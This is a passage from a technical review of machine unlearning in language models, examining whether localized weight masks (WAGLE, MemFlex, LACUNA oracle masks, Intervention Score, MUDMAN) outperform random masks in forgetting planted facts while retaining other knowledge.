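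These are arguably not the published methods, since Lee and colleagues rewrote WAGLE and MemFlex to rank value vectors. For WAGLE, they also estimated γ from the retain set's curvature instead of using Jia and colleagues' value. For MemFlex, they set the cosine threshold to 0.95 and adjusted the size threshold until about 10 per cent of the vectors passed.

Lee and colleagues answered part of this objection with three further experiments on Llama. In the third, WAGLE ranked individual weights, as its developers intended, and each mask selected 80 per cent of the weights for updating.

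| Experiment | Random: AUES | WAGLE: AUES | Random: MU95 | WAGLE: MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, 5% of value vectors | 0.521 ± 0.004 | 0.526 | −14.34 ± 0.48 | −16.82 |
| RMU, 10% of value vectors | 0.493 ± 0.003 | 0.498 | −18.95 ± 0.28 | −19.15 |
| NPO, 80% of single weights | 0.536 ± 0.001 | 0.532 | −11.40 ± 0.02 | −13.54 |

WAGLE had a slightly better AUES in the first two experiments and a worse MU95 in all three, although the difference under RMU is within the spread. The last row matters most because it removes the objection about units for WAGLE. Nobody has run the equivalent test for MemFlex with its original LoRA modules, so its poor results have been shown only for the rewritten version.

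The last row seems to contradict Jia and colleagues, who found that a random mask did far worse than WAGLE with the same objective and dataset. However, the two studies used different models and may have used different values of γ. Jia and colleagues also compared models that had lost between 31 and 53 per cent of their utility, while MU95 compares models that have lost 5 per cent. Random masks could behave like method A in the invented example and WAGLE like method B, with nearly equal areas but a different method ahead at different points on the curve. The comparison at a 5 per cent loss is more relevant for a model that has to stay useful.

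None of these tables includes a full update, so they test the scoring rules rather than masking itself. Comparing the random masks with one another still gives some evidence about how narrow a mask should be. On Llama, a random mask over 10 per cent of the value vectors, which lets about 2 per cent of the model change, had an MU95 of −14.87. A random mask over 80 per cent of all weights had an MU95 of −11.40 and a slightly higher AUES. For the same loss of utility, the model forgot more when far more of it could change. This is the opposite of what one would expect if updating fewer weights protected the rest, but the kind of weight may also have affected the result, since the narrow masks let only value vectors change.

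Lee and colleagues doubt that scoring rules fail because they pick the wrong weights. They trained the forget set into chosen value vectors, and masks over those same vectors had no clear advantage over random masks either.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Image classifiers allow a stricter test of whether a mask's choice of weights matters. In the comparison of saliency masks, random masks and full updates mentioned earlier, Habbati and colleagues made ResNet-18, a small image network, forget one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each mask let half of the weights change. The experiments covered ten classes per dataset, with three training seeds each. Habbati and colleagues mainly asked how much of the forgotten class survived inside the network, so the results are better evidence about the choice of weights than about how well a mask protects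 other classes.

On CIFAR-10, no network labelled any image with the forgotten class after unlearning. To check whether the networks still held information about the class, Habbati and colleagues averaged the internal features of five of its images and tried to recognize others by their closeness to that average. This worked for 93.2 per cent of images after saliency masking, 93.9 per cent after random masking and 93.6 per cent after the full update, compared with 41.5 per cent in a network retrained without the class. An equivalence test showed that the three updates differed by no more than five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, this method was too noisy to show whether the updates differed. A simple classifier trained on the features also gave equal results for the three updates, but it recognized the class almost as well in the retrained networks, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

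Two of their supporting arguments are weaker than they look. They point out that a saliency mask overlaps with an independent random mask exactly as much as chance predicts, but that is true of any mask, good or bad. They also describe the saliency masks for different classes as highly overlapping. Of the weights in at least one of two such masks, about 40 per cent were in both, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. An overlap this close to chance is weak evidence that saliency picks the same weights for every class.

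They first suggested that the results were equal because the forget gradient is concentrated in the last layers, so every mask changes the same part of the network. They tested this by freezing the last block and the output layer and training only the earlier weights, which are a quarter of the total. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, and on CIFAR-100 the network classified the other classes as well as a retrained network did. Forgetting at the output therefore didn't require changing the layers where the gradient was largest.

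The choice of layers to update affected how much information about the forgotten images remained in the network. On CIFAR-100, Habbati and colleagues could recognize 59.0 per cent of the forgotten images from their features when only early layers had changed, compared with 25.5 per cent after saliency masking, the same figure as for a retrained network. In these classifiers, choosing weights at random across the network worked as well as choosing them by saliency. They did not test any language models, and transformers may distribute their gradients differently.

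## Do the selected weights hold the knowledge?

Scored masks may fail to beat random masks because the scoring rules pick the wrong weights, or because picking the right ones makes little difference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which weights hold the knowledge, and no measurement on an ordinary model shows this conclusively.

### Why one attribution method cannot verify another

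Boglioni and colleagues argue that checking a mask against the weights another attribution method selects is circular, because it measures how far the two methods agree, and both can be wrong in the same way. For example, the heavy overlap between saliency and Fisher masks in image classifiers is weak evidence that either mask finds the weights that store a class. Both scores are computed from the forget gradient, so they would agree even if that gradient had nothing to do with where the network stores the class.

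Another common check is to edit the selected weights and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A successful edit shows that these weights can change the answer, but other weights may be able to as well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2024) give an example where the editing evidence looks strong but the localization clearly fails. The best possible edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. Editing experiments therefore need random locations as a control, just as scored masks need to be compared with random masks.

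Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already tested the link between location and editing fact by fact. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Causal tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject, such as "Paris", so that the model loses the answer. It then copies the undisturbed activations of a few layers back in and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Hase and colleagues then overwrote each fact at several layers with ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix. If causal tracing showed where to intervene, edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

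A ceiling effect may explain part of this result, because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning and a task closer to unlearning, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer. Across all their methods and tasks, the layer and the tracing effect together explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in success than the layer alone. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Causal tracing also follows information through activations, which does not necessarily show which weights are best to change.

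Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided the circularity by putting the knowledge in known weights. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as a new variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of a model that predated it, changing only 0.1 or 1 per cent of the value vectors, chosen at random. They then tested whether five localization methods could find the corresponding neurons.

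When a memory was planted in 0.1 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, integrated gradients, the attribution rule behind DEPN, found 29 per cent of them in a selection of the same size. Two methods adapted from pruning, which learn a mask over all neurons at once, found 46 and 49 per cent. A random selection would find 0.1 per cent. Even a perfect method might miss some planted neurons, because they may not all contribute to the memory.

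Knowledge from pretraining was harder to isolate. In the same model, Chang and colleagues silenced the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete, a pruning-based method, linked to a memorized passage. Accuracy fell by 57.7 points on that passage, but also by an average of 14.7 points on other memorized passages. In GPT2-XL, silencing the neurons for one postal address damaged other addresses too. The experiment can't show whether Hard Concrete picked up neurons that don't belong to the passage or the model really uses the same neurons for several related passages.

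### Vectors that encode a concept

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for where knowledge is stored in models that nobody had tampered with. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output embeddings gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one value vector in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "wand". Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how clearly each vector's top tokens pointed to a single concept, then reviewed the best candidates by hand.

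They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept the vector only if the model's answers about its concept changed substantially while answers about five other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 vectors in LLaMA-2 and 180 in OLMo-7B, which make up the ConceptVectors test set. The noise test makes the choice less circular because it shows that the model uses the vector, but it doesn't rule out that the concept is also stored elsewhere.

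The table gives results for LLaMA-2. Token overlap compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The last two columns measure how similar the model's answers are to its original ones. In all three columns, 1 means no change.

| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a penalty on other changes | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
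| The same, updating only MLP output matrices | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, adapted to remove facts | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle (oracle) | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning changed the answers drastically but barely changed the concept vectors. The third row is the most relevant to masking, because training there could change only the MLP output matrices, which consist of value vectors, and still left the concept vectors almost unchanged. A mask can include the weights that store the knowledge, but changing other weights may be an easier way to satisfy the unlearning objective.

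Needle adds noise to the vector known to encode the concept, then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone. This removes the concept's tokens from the vector almost completely. The model's answers about the concept still changed less than with any other method, probably because other parameters also encode the concept. Answers about other concepts changed nearly as much as those about the target, so damaging a known site did not produce very selective forgetting. Much of this side effect may come from the gradient ascent, since noise alone had passed the test for sparing other concepts.

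Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Their evidence covers only one MLP vector per concept, and only concepts that have a clear vector. Fine-tuning spreads small changes over billions of weights, and some of those changes may have damaged other traces of the concept. Hong and colleagues found that two adversarial prompts raised the average activation of the concept vectors from 2.14 to about 3.1 in a model unlearned with gradient difference. The same prompts raised it from 2.50 to 3.34 and 3.58 in the original model. The prompts raise activation with or without unlearning, so the rise shows that the vectors remain available but not that the prompts reverse what unlearning did.

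### Unlearning inside and outside a known site

Lee and colleagues asked what an oracle mask would gain over a random mask. Their experiment has four steps.

1. Train every parameter of a model on the retain set. This model has never seen the forget set, so it is also the model that unlearning should ideally recover.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and train the forget set into them, with everything else frozen. A retain loss with λ = 2 keeps the other answers in place.
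3. Choose another 10 per cent of the value vectors at random from those outside the planted region.
4. Starting from the model of step 2, run the same unlearning objective twice, once on the planted vectors and once on the vectors from step 3.

They did this on TOFU with five random seeds, two models and four objectives. The objectives were NPO, RMU, a preference loss (DPO) that favours refusals over the original answers, and a form of gradient ascent (WGA) that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. Higher values are better on both measures in the table.

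| Model | Objective | AUES: random | AUES: oracle | MU95: random | MU95: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Llama | DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
| Llama | RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| OLMo | WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| OLMo | NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
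| OLMo | DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
| OLMo | RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

The oracle mask is ahead in nine of the sixteen comparisons, about as many as chance would give, and the lowest p-value is 0.31. The same experiment with NPO on LUME, a set of invented personal records, gave an AUES of 0.482 for the oracle mask and 0.473 for the random mask (p = 0.44).

A high p-value does not prove that two masks are equally good. There were only five seeds, and with NPO on Llama the MU95 of the random masks had a standard deviation of 1.9, twice the gap between the two averages. The significance tests also resample blends of the same trained models as if they were independent observations. The averages are more convincing, because on TOFU the two masks never differ by more than 0.007 in AUES, whereas the scored masks in the earlier comparison fell behind random masks by up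 to 0.074. Perfect localization may still help slightly, but a large advantage would have shown up.

A loss on the model's answers might give too little guidance about what the planted vectors should become to make use of the information in the oracle mask. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced that loss with one that pulls each layer's MLP output towards that of the model from step 1. On Llama, the only model they tried, random masks reproduced those outputs about as well as the oracle mask did.

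The planted vectors were frozen in the random-mask runs, so they kept exactly the values that training on the forget set had given them. The model stopped giving the answers because changes to other weights counteracted these vectors, which the scores do not capture.

A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose a planted neuron with activation 1 adds 2 to the score of a secret answer, and another neuron, also with activation 1, adds nothing. Unlearning can bring the score to 0 under the oracle mask by removing the planted neuron's contribution, or under the random mask by making the other neuron contribute −2. If a rephrased question then activates the planted neuron at 1 but the other neuron at only 0.25, the oracle-mask model still gives a score of 0, but the random-mask model gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the secret may reappear. Lee and colleagues tested neither rephrased questions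 nor further training, so their result covers how well a model forgets and retains at the time of unlearning, not whether the forgetting lasts longer under an oracle mask.

### How LACUNA plants personal data

LACUNA, released by Boglioni and colleagues in July 2026, adds a relearning test and a direct measure of which weights unlearning changed. It consists of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, that store the personal details of invented people at known locations in the weights.

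Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 profiles from a synthetic dataset into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5 per cent of the weights. They excluded the embeddings, the normalization weights and the last two transformer blocks from this assignment. They then continued pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of articles, posts and reviews about the invented people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could update every weight, but text about a person in a given group could update only that group's weights. Five per cent was a practical minimum, since neither model memorized the details usefully with 1 or 2 per cent.

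Without further training, the models were poor at answering questions about what they had memorized. Boglioni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the last two blocks with LoRA on questions about 150 of the people and excluded those people from the tests, which cover email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. For each field, the forget set has 100 people from three groups and the retain set has 100 from the other three, all with details that the model can recite.

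LACUNA's forget and retain questions always cover different kinds of detail, such as email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep. Some methods unlearned poorly when both sets covered the same kind. LACUNA's retention test is therefore easier than one in which the model must forget one person's email address and keep another's.

### Localization precision

Boglioni and colleagues measure localization precision as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Each weight gets a score that reflects how unlearning changed it, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. Suppose unlearning moves two planted weights by 0.9 and 0.4, and three other weights by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each planted weight with each of the three others gives six pairs. The planted weight moved further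 in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the changes have nothing to do with the planted site, the AUC is 0.5.

Besides scoring a weight's change by its size, one can score it higher if it reverses the weight's change during planting, or if it is larger than the change the same method makes in a model without the planted data. Boglioni and colleagues computed several such scores and a combination of them, and used the best result for each method.

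They compared four methods. AlphaEdit, an editing method, changes MLP output matrices in five early and middle layers. MemFlex updates only selected modules, and SimNPO can update every weight. OracleGrad uses gradient difference with the oracle mask, which covers the three forget groups. The table shows results for email addresses in the smaller model.

| Method | Forget tokens still correct | Retain tokens still correct | AUC |
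|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

Across all four fields and both models, SimNPO's AUC stays between 0.512 and 0.516 and OracleGrad's between 0.910 and 0.915, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex never exceed 0.501. Unlearning with SimNPO also lowers the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, compared with at most 1.5 points for OracleGrad.

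OracleGrad's AUC is high by construction, since it can change only weights inside the planted site. The AUC may fall short of 1 because some planted weights never moved. If 83 per cent of them moved and the rest tied with the frozen weights at zero, the AUC would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

SimNPO's small margin over 0.5 does not show that it specifically targeted the weights where the forgotten people's information was planted. When Boglioni and colleagues also counted the weights planted with the retained people's information as hits, the AUC on email addresses rose slightly, to 0.519. If SimNPO changed both groups of weights equally, that result would imply an AUC of about 0.516 when only the forgotten people's weights count as hits, close to the reported 0.515.

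Low precision on LACUNA is also partly a result of how the data went in. Consider a weight matrix W that turns inputs x into outputs. For one token, the gradient of the weight in row i and column j is

∂ℓ/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j

where δ_i measures how the loss responds to output i. All the weights in a row share δ_i, and all those in a column share x_j. LACUNA scatters its planted weights at random through each matrix, so neither factor distinguishes a planted weight from its neighbours. A method that follows the gradient should therefore have an AUC close to 0.5 however well it works otherwise. Choosing the right modules can't help much either, because every maskable module contains about the same share of planted weights.

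Localization may have succeeded for Chang and colleagues because they planted whole value vectors, and attribution scores for neurons depend on the value vector itself. LACUNA's results leave open whether existing methods could find knowledge stored in whole neurons or modules. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized about as well with these as with scattered weights. The team chose scattered weights because they require no assumptions about the architecture. A version of LACUNA with the structured masks would be a fairer test of methods that select neurons or modules.

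### The relearning test in LACUNA

To see whether the forgotten details could return, Boglioni and colleagues repeated the question-answering fine-tuning on each unlearned model, using memorized people who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had a detail leak at least once in 200 prompting attempts. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for large parts of the forget set. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

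Boglioni and colleagues interpret this as a sign that precise updates erase knowledge, while imprecise ones only hide it. The results for numerical fields fit this interpretation less well. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO withstood the test as well as OracleGrad, although it had barely favoured the planted weights. For driver's licences, both methods leaked the same people's numbers, so those numbers may be hard to remove. MemFlex, with an AUC of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Boglioni and colleagues do not explain this exception.

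The leaks may also be due to incomplete forgetting. Before the relearning test, the smaller model still correctly produced 63 per cent of the email tokens targeted for forgetting after AlphaEdit and 37 per cent after MemFlex, so it did not need to relearn those. The larger model generally leaked much less, and Boglioni and colleagues are unsure whether it had forgotten more thoroughly or their attack was too weak for it.

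### Do the two experiments disagree?

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from updating the right weights, but Boglioni and colleagues present their oracle as proof that precise updates work better. The two experiments differ in nearly every important respect.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mask unit | Value vector | Single weight |
| Planted site | 10% of value vectors | 15% of maskable weights |
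| Planting | Fine-tuning on the forget set | Continued pretraining with ordinary text |
| Retained facts | Learned by all parameters | Planted in separate weights |
| Oracle compared with | Same objective, equal random mask | Other methods and objectives |
| Outcome | Forgetting against retention | The same, plus AUC and relearning |

The choice of comparison matters most. LACUNA reports no run of gradient difference, in its main text or appendices, with either a random mask of the same size or every weight free to change. OracleGrad differs from the methods it is compared with in its objective, the number of weights it can update, and the location of those weights, and any of these could account for its lead. When Lee and colleagues changed only the location, the lead disappeared.

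OracleGrad's updates also cannot overwrite the facts it must keep, because those facts lie in weights that its mask excludes. An ordinary model wouldn't provide this protection. A random mask covering 15 per cent of the maskable weights would let updates change about 15 per cent of the weights that hold planted facts about retained people. In Lee and colleagues' models, training on the retain set had already shaped the value vectors that later received the forget set, and an oracle mask could not separate the two. Separate storage may explain why OracleGrad retained so much, and precise updates might not help retention in a model where facts share weights.

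The missing experiment would take fairly little work because LACUNA's models and masks are public. It would run gradient difference under the oracle mask and under random masks of equal size that avoid all the planted weights, tune the learning rate for each, and repeat the relearning test. If the models forgot equally well under both kinds of mask but leaked more afterwards under the random masks, then location would matter for lasting removal but not for the immediate trade-off between forgetting and retention. That outcome would be consistent with both papers, but at present it is a reasonable guess supported mainly by the email results. Finding the storage site also doesn't settle where to update. In an experiment by Qian and colleagues, a score that identified the planted site with an AUC of 0.981 agreed with the better intervention for only 17 of 36 facts.

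### From planted knowledge to ordinary training

An experimenter knows where planted knowledge is because every other weight was frozen while the model learned it. In ordinary training, each example can move every weight a little, so there may be no compact site to find. LACUNA's models memorized fewer details when masks confined the learning than when all weights could change, which suggests that unrestricted training would use more of the weights. Chang and colleagues found a similar spread in GPT2-XL. Silencing a few neurons in each of 47 layers erased a memorized passage much more effectively than silencing the same total number in a single layer. The exception was a layer near the input, where silencing neurons also damaged other passages.

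Knowledge from fine-tuning may also be easier to remove. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 28,600 facts for comparing pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on the forget data before unlearning made forgetting smoother and retention 10 to 50 per cent higher. Unlearning pretrained facts directly was unstable, and the facts tended to return. Lee and colleagues planted their facts by fine-tuning, so their absolute scores may overstate how well unlearning works on pretrained knowledge. LACUNA's continued pretraining is closer to how a model normally learns, although its billions of tokens of repeated questions and answers are not typical of pretraining.

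Planting the knowledge seems to give localization its best chance, because the site is small and known exactly. If an oracle mask has no clear advantage there, one might expect even less from a scored mask in an ordinary model. But Lee and colleagues chose both the planted vectors and the control vectors at random, so the neurons in the two regions were of the same kind. The reason for updating value vectors is that some neurons may be active on the forget questions and inactive on the retain questions. Ordinary training might store a fact in such neurons, as the concept vectors suggest, so updating them could preserve other knowledge in a way this experiment could not detect. However, the scored masks in Lee and colleagues' earlier comparison had no clear advantage over random masks even when all parameters had learned the forget set. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their oracle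 result carries over to models trained that way.

Boglioni and colleagues accept that dense models may not store memories in any one place. They suggest confining sensitive details in the training data to chosen weights from the start, so that nobody has to look for them later. Masks that do this also weaken memorization, which is hardly a drawback for private data. However, the developer has to know before training which data someone may later want removed.

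## Choosing weights by the effect of updating them

Most scoring rules start from a weight's link to the knowledge to be forgotten, whereas Qian and colleagues start from the effect of updating the weight. They argue that developers should choose a mask by where training best removes a fact, which is a separate question from where the model stores it.

### Planted facts in two places

Qian and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by planting 36 synthetic facts either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter. A localization score, computed without any unlearning results, distinguished the two storage sites with an AUC of 0.981 and ordered 17 of 18 pairs of facts correctly. They then used NPO to unlearn every fact at both sites, with the same batches, steps and seeds and about six million trainable parameters at each. They scored each update by J, the gain in forgetting minus the damage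 to other behaviour. Updating the site where the fact was stored gave the higher J for only 17 of the 36 facts, while updating the LoRA adapter gave the higher J for 35.

LoRA's general advantage is enough to explain why the storage site was the better place to update for 17 facts. The 18 pairs suggest that half the facts were stored in the adapter and half in the model's own weights. If updating LoRA had always worked better, the storage site would have been the better place for exactly 18 facts. Updating the model's own weights worked better once, apparently for a fact stored in the adapter, which lowers the count to 17. A locator that always identified the storage site correctly would therefore also have picked the better place for 17 facts.

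LoRA's average lead in J was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.157 to 0.224. This lead did not clearly depend on where the fact was, since the correlation between the localization score and the lead was −0.23, which could easily be chance with 36 facts. The experiment therefore shows that the kind of parameter can matter far more than the storage site, but it does not show that the storage site is useless for choosing among parameters of the same kind. The oracle experiment by Lee and colleagues is better evidence on that point, since both of its masks covered value vectors.

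### Intervention Score

The rule that Qian and colleagues propose, Intervention Score, estimates what one unlearning step would do if only one group of weights could change. Let u be the direction the unlearning objective sets at the original parameters θ_o, so that a full step subtracts ηu for a small step size η. Let u_g be the same direction with zeros outside group g. To first order, the restricted step changes any loss ℓ_q as follows:

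ℓ_q(θ_o − ηu_g) ≈ ℓ_q(θ_o) − η ∇ℓ_q · u_g

Per unit of step size, the change is e_q = −∇ℓ_q · u_g. Qian and colleagues compute it on four kinds of example: the forget set (F), the retain set (R), protected behaviour that the retain set does not cover (P), and neutral material (N). If each loss is the ordinary prediction error, a positive e_F means forgetting and a positive e_R or e_P means harm. The score is

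s = (e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0)) / (|e_N| + ε)

The numerator is the predicted forgetting minus the larger of the two predicted harms. The denominator lowers the score of groups whose update would also change the model's behaviour on unrelated text, and ε is a small constant. In the main experiments, each group is one value vector, and the mask includes the highest-scoring vectors, up to a fixed number of weights.

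This example has two neurons, each with two output weights. The objective is gradient difference, for which u is the retain gradient minus the forget gradient.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on forget examples | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient on retain examples | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient on protected examples | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gradient on neutral examples | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
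| Update direction u | (−1, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Forgetting, e_F | 4 | 4 |
| Retain harm, e_R | 2 | −1 |
| Protected harm, e_P | 3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral change, e_N | 1 | −0.5 |
| Score, ignoring ε | 1 | 7 |

Saliency ranks A higher because it has the larger forget gradient. Updating either neuron should produce the same amount of forgetting, but updating A would do more harm to retained and protected behaviour, so Intervention Score ranks B higher.

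The score leaves out the optimizer's rescaling, although it is meant to describe the actual update. Under AdamW, whose first step depends mainly on the signs of u, A's predicted forgetting would stay at 4 while B's would fall to 2. For harmful groups, whose numerators are negative, the denominator also gives less specific updates a higher rank. A numerator of −2 gives a score of −2 when |e_N| is 1 but −0.5 when |e_N| is 4. This matters only if the mask is large enough to include groups with negative scores.

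### Different objectives, different masks

The mask depends on the objective because u does. On Natural-TOFU, their version of TOFU, Qian and colleagues selected equally large masks for NPO and SimNPO. Of the value vectors in at least one mask, 14.3 per cent were in both, so each mask shared a quarter of its vectors with the other. Two random masks of this size would share about 1 per cent or less. Some of the difference between the NPO and SimNPO masks may be sampling noise, since Qian and colleagues do not report how much two NPO masks chosen from different data would overlap.

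Changing only the size of the forget gradient can change the scores. The example above also applies to NPO, which starts with the same forget gradient. SimNPO usually starts with a smaller one. If it is a tenth as large and the retain gradient stays the same, the update direction for A becomes (1.7, −0.1), and A's e_F falls from 4 to −5. Updating A would then make the forget answers more likely, because the retain term outweighs the forget term. B's e_F is still positive, at 0.4.

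The ranking of existing scoring rules also changed with the unlearning objective. On the LACUNA models from Boglioni and colleagues, a rule called Projected Causal ranked first of ten under NPO but eighth under SimNPO, while a mask version of FILA rose from eighth to second.

### Do located weights go out of date?

Unlearning changes the model, so scores computed beforehand can become outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied how much this matters for masks based on circuits. The team, which includes CLUE's developers, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on several tasks and repeatedly measured how strongly each connection affected the output. Circuits changed even for tasks that the model already performed perfectly. Connections in attention changed considerably more than those in MLPs.

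They then trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while updating only 800 components, where a component is a weight matrix in an MLP or an attention head. Components from the initial circuit did no better than 800 random ones with the same balance of attention and MLP components, although both masks did better than training every component. The circuit-based mask outperformed the random one only when it covered 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80 per cent of the total.

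To explain why unlearning papers report better results for located masks, Chen and colleagues compared two tasks. One was the biology part of WMDP, which mainly tests knowledge in MLPs. The other was induction, the attention-based skill of completing a repeated pattern. They measured retention as accuracy on a set of science questions.

| Components updated | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
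|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The located mask beat the random one by 0.020 and 0.016 on biology but by only 0.003 and 0.008 on induction. Chen and colleagues expected this pattern if MLP circuits stay in place long enough for an old circuit to remain useful. But the differences are small, and the explanation fits poorly with the TOFU results of Lee and colleagues, which also concern facts and MLP weights.

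The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from a different mask, which Chen and colleagues made by fine-tuning the whole model and finding the circuit afterwards. Using this mask in a new run from the original weights clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic and on the task to be preserved. The mask is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a method, because making it requires completing the training it was meant to guide. Gradients might predict the later circuit with less compute. The circuit shifted less during training with WAGLE or DEPN masks than with CLUE's usual mask, but accuracy on the preserved task was about the same.

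Unlearning experiments have also found that the weights to target change during unlearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a test on a 14-million-parameter model in which they computed the forget gradient once, before unlearning, and reused it. This worked about as well as their full method at first, but later the stored gradient was too outdated to help. In image generators, *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) found that the neurons linked to a concept changed after every update, and its method recomputes the mask each time. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use changing masks for a series of unlearning requests.

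### Small swaps late in the run

Qian and colleagues revise a mask only once, and only if a short trial suggests that it will help. On Natural-TOFU the procedure works like this:

1. Train with the initial mask for 160 of 200 steps, then save a checkpoint.
2. Run two 20-step trials from that checkpoint, one with the current mask and one in which the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of selected vectors give way to the highest-scoring unselected ones.
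3. If the swap does not raise J by more than a threshold, finish with the current mask. Qian and colleagues set the threshold on separate development runs.
4. Otherwise, restart from the checkpoint with swaps of 0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent, run all five to the end, and keep the model with the highest J.

The swaps use the scores from before unlearning, so the procedure tests whether the borderline choices still look right late in the run, but it would miss a vector that had a low score at first and became important later.

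If the full comparison isn't triggered, the extra trial brings the total to 220 steps, or 1.10 times the compute of a fixed mask. If it is triggered, the first 160 steps and five endings of 40 steps each add up to 360 steps, or 1.80 times the compute. On the main gradient-difference test on LACUNA, six of 12 runs triggered the full comparison, for an average of 1.45 times. Trying all five masks from five different checkpoints would take 16 times as much compute as a fixed mask.

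The gains were modest. Mean J on that test rose from 102.46 to 102.63, with a median gain of 0.0025. In a repeat with new seeds and three of the four kinds of personal detail, two of nine runs triggered and the mean gain was 0.01. On Natural-TOFU, revision added 0.002 under NPO and 0.005 under SimNPO.

Qian and colleagues report six wins, six ties and no losses on the main test, but a loss was impossible because the unchanged mask is always one of the five candidates and they choose among them using the same J they report. Keeping the best of five runs would raise the average even if the swaps only had random effects. A control that swaps in random vectors and also keeps the best of five would show how much of the gain comes from the score.

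### Blocking updates that conflict with retention

MUDMAN chooses a new mask at every step, with a rule that Sondej and colleagues call disruption masking. If f_i and r_i are the current gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss, the rule is

m_i = 1 if f_i and r_i have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The rule therefore allows only updates that would lower both losses if they were small enough. One batch gives a noisy estimate of r_i, so MUDMAN uses a running average of recent retain gradients. When the model already fits the retain examples almost perfectly, even this average may be close to zero, and its sign is a poor guide to the effect of a larger step.

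About half of the weights pass at each step, but the set changes between steps. If the signs were independent from step to step, only about one weight in a million would go 20 steps without an update. Disruption masking therefore limits the direction of the updates much more than the number of weights that eventually change. Sondej and colleagues also tried selecting weights by a tuned percentile, and the best share was again about half.

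MUDMAN also trains a second copy of the model to recover the forget knowledge, takes the forget gradient from that copy, and rescales the gradient to a constant size. In tests on three models with up to one billion parameters, MUDMAN beat an earlier method, TAR, by 40 per cent on forgetting measured after further training. Removing the sign mask undid most of this improvement, but the sign mask was not compared with a random mask that blocks half the weights at each step.

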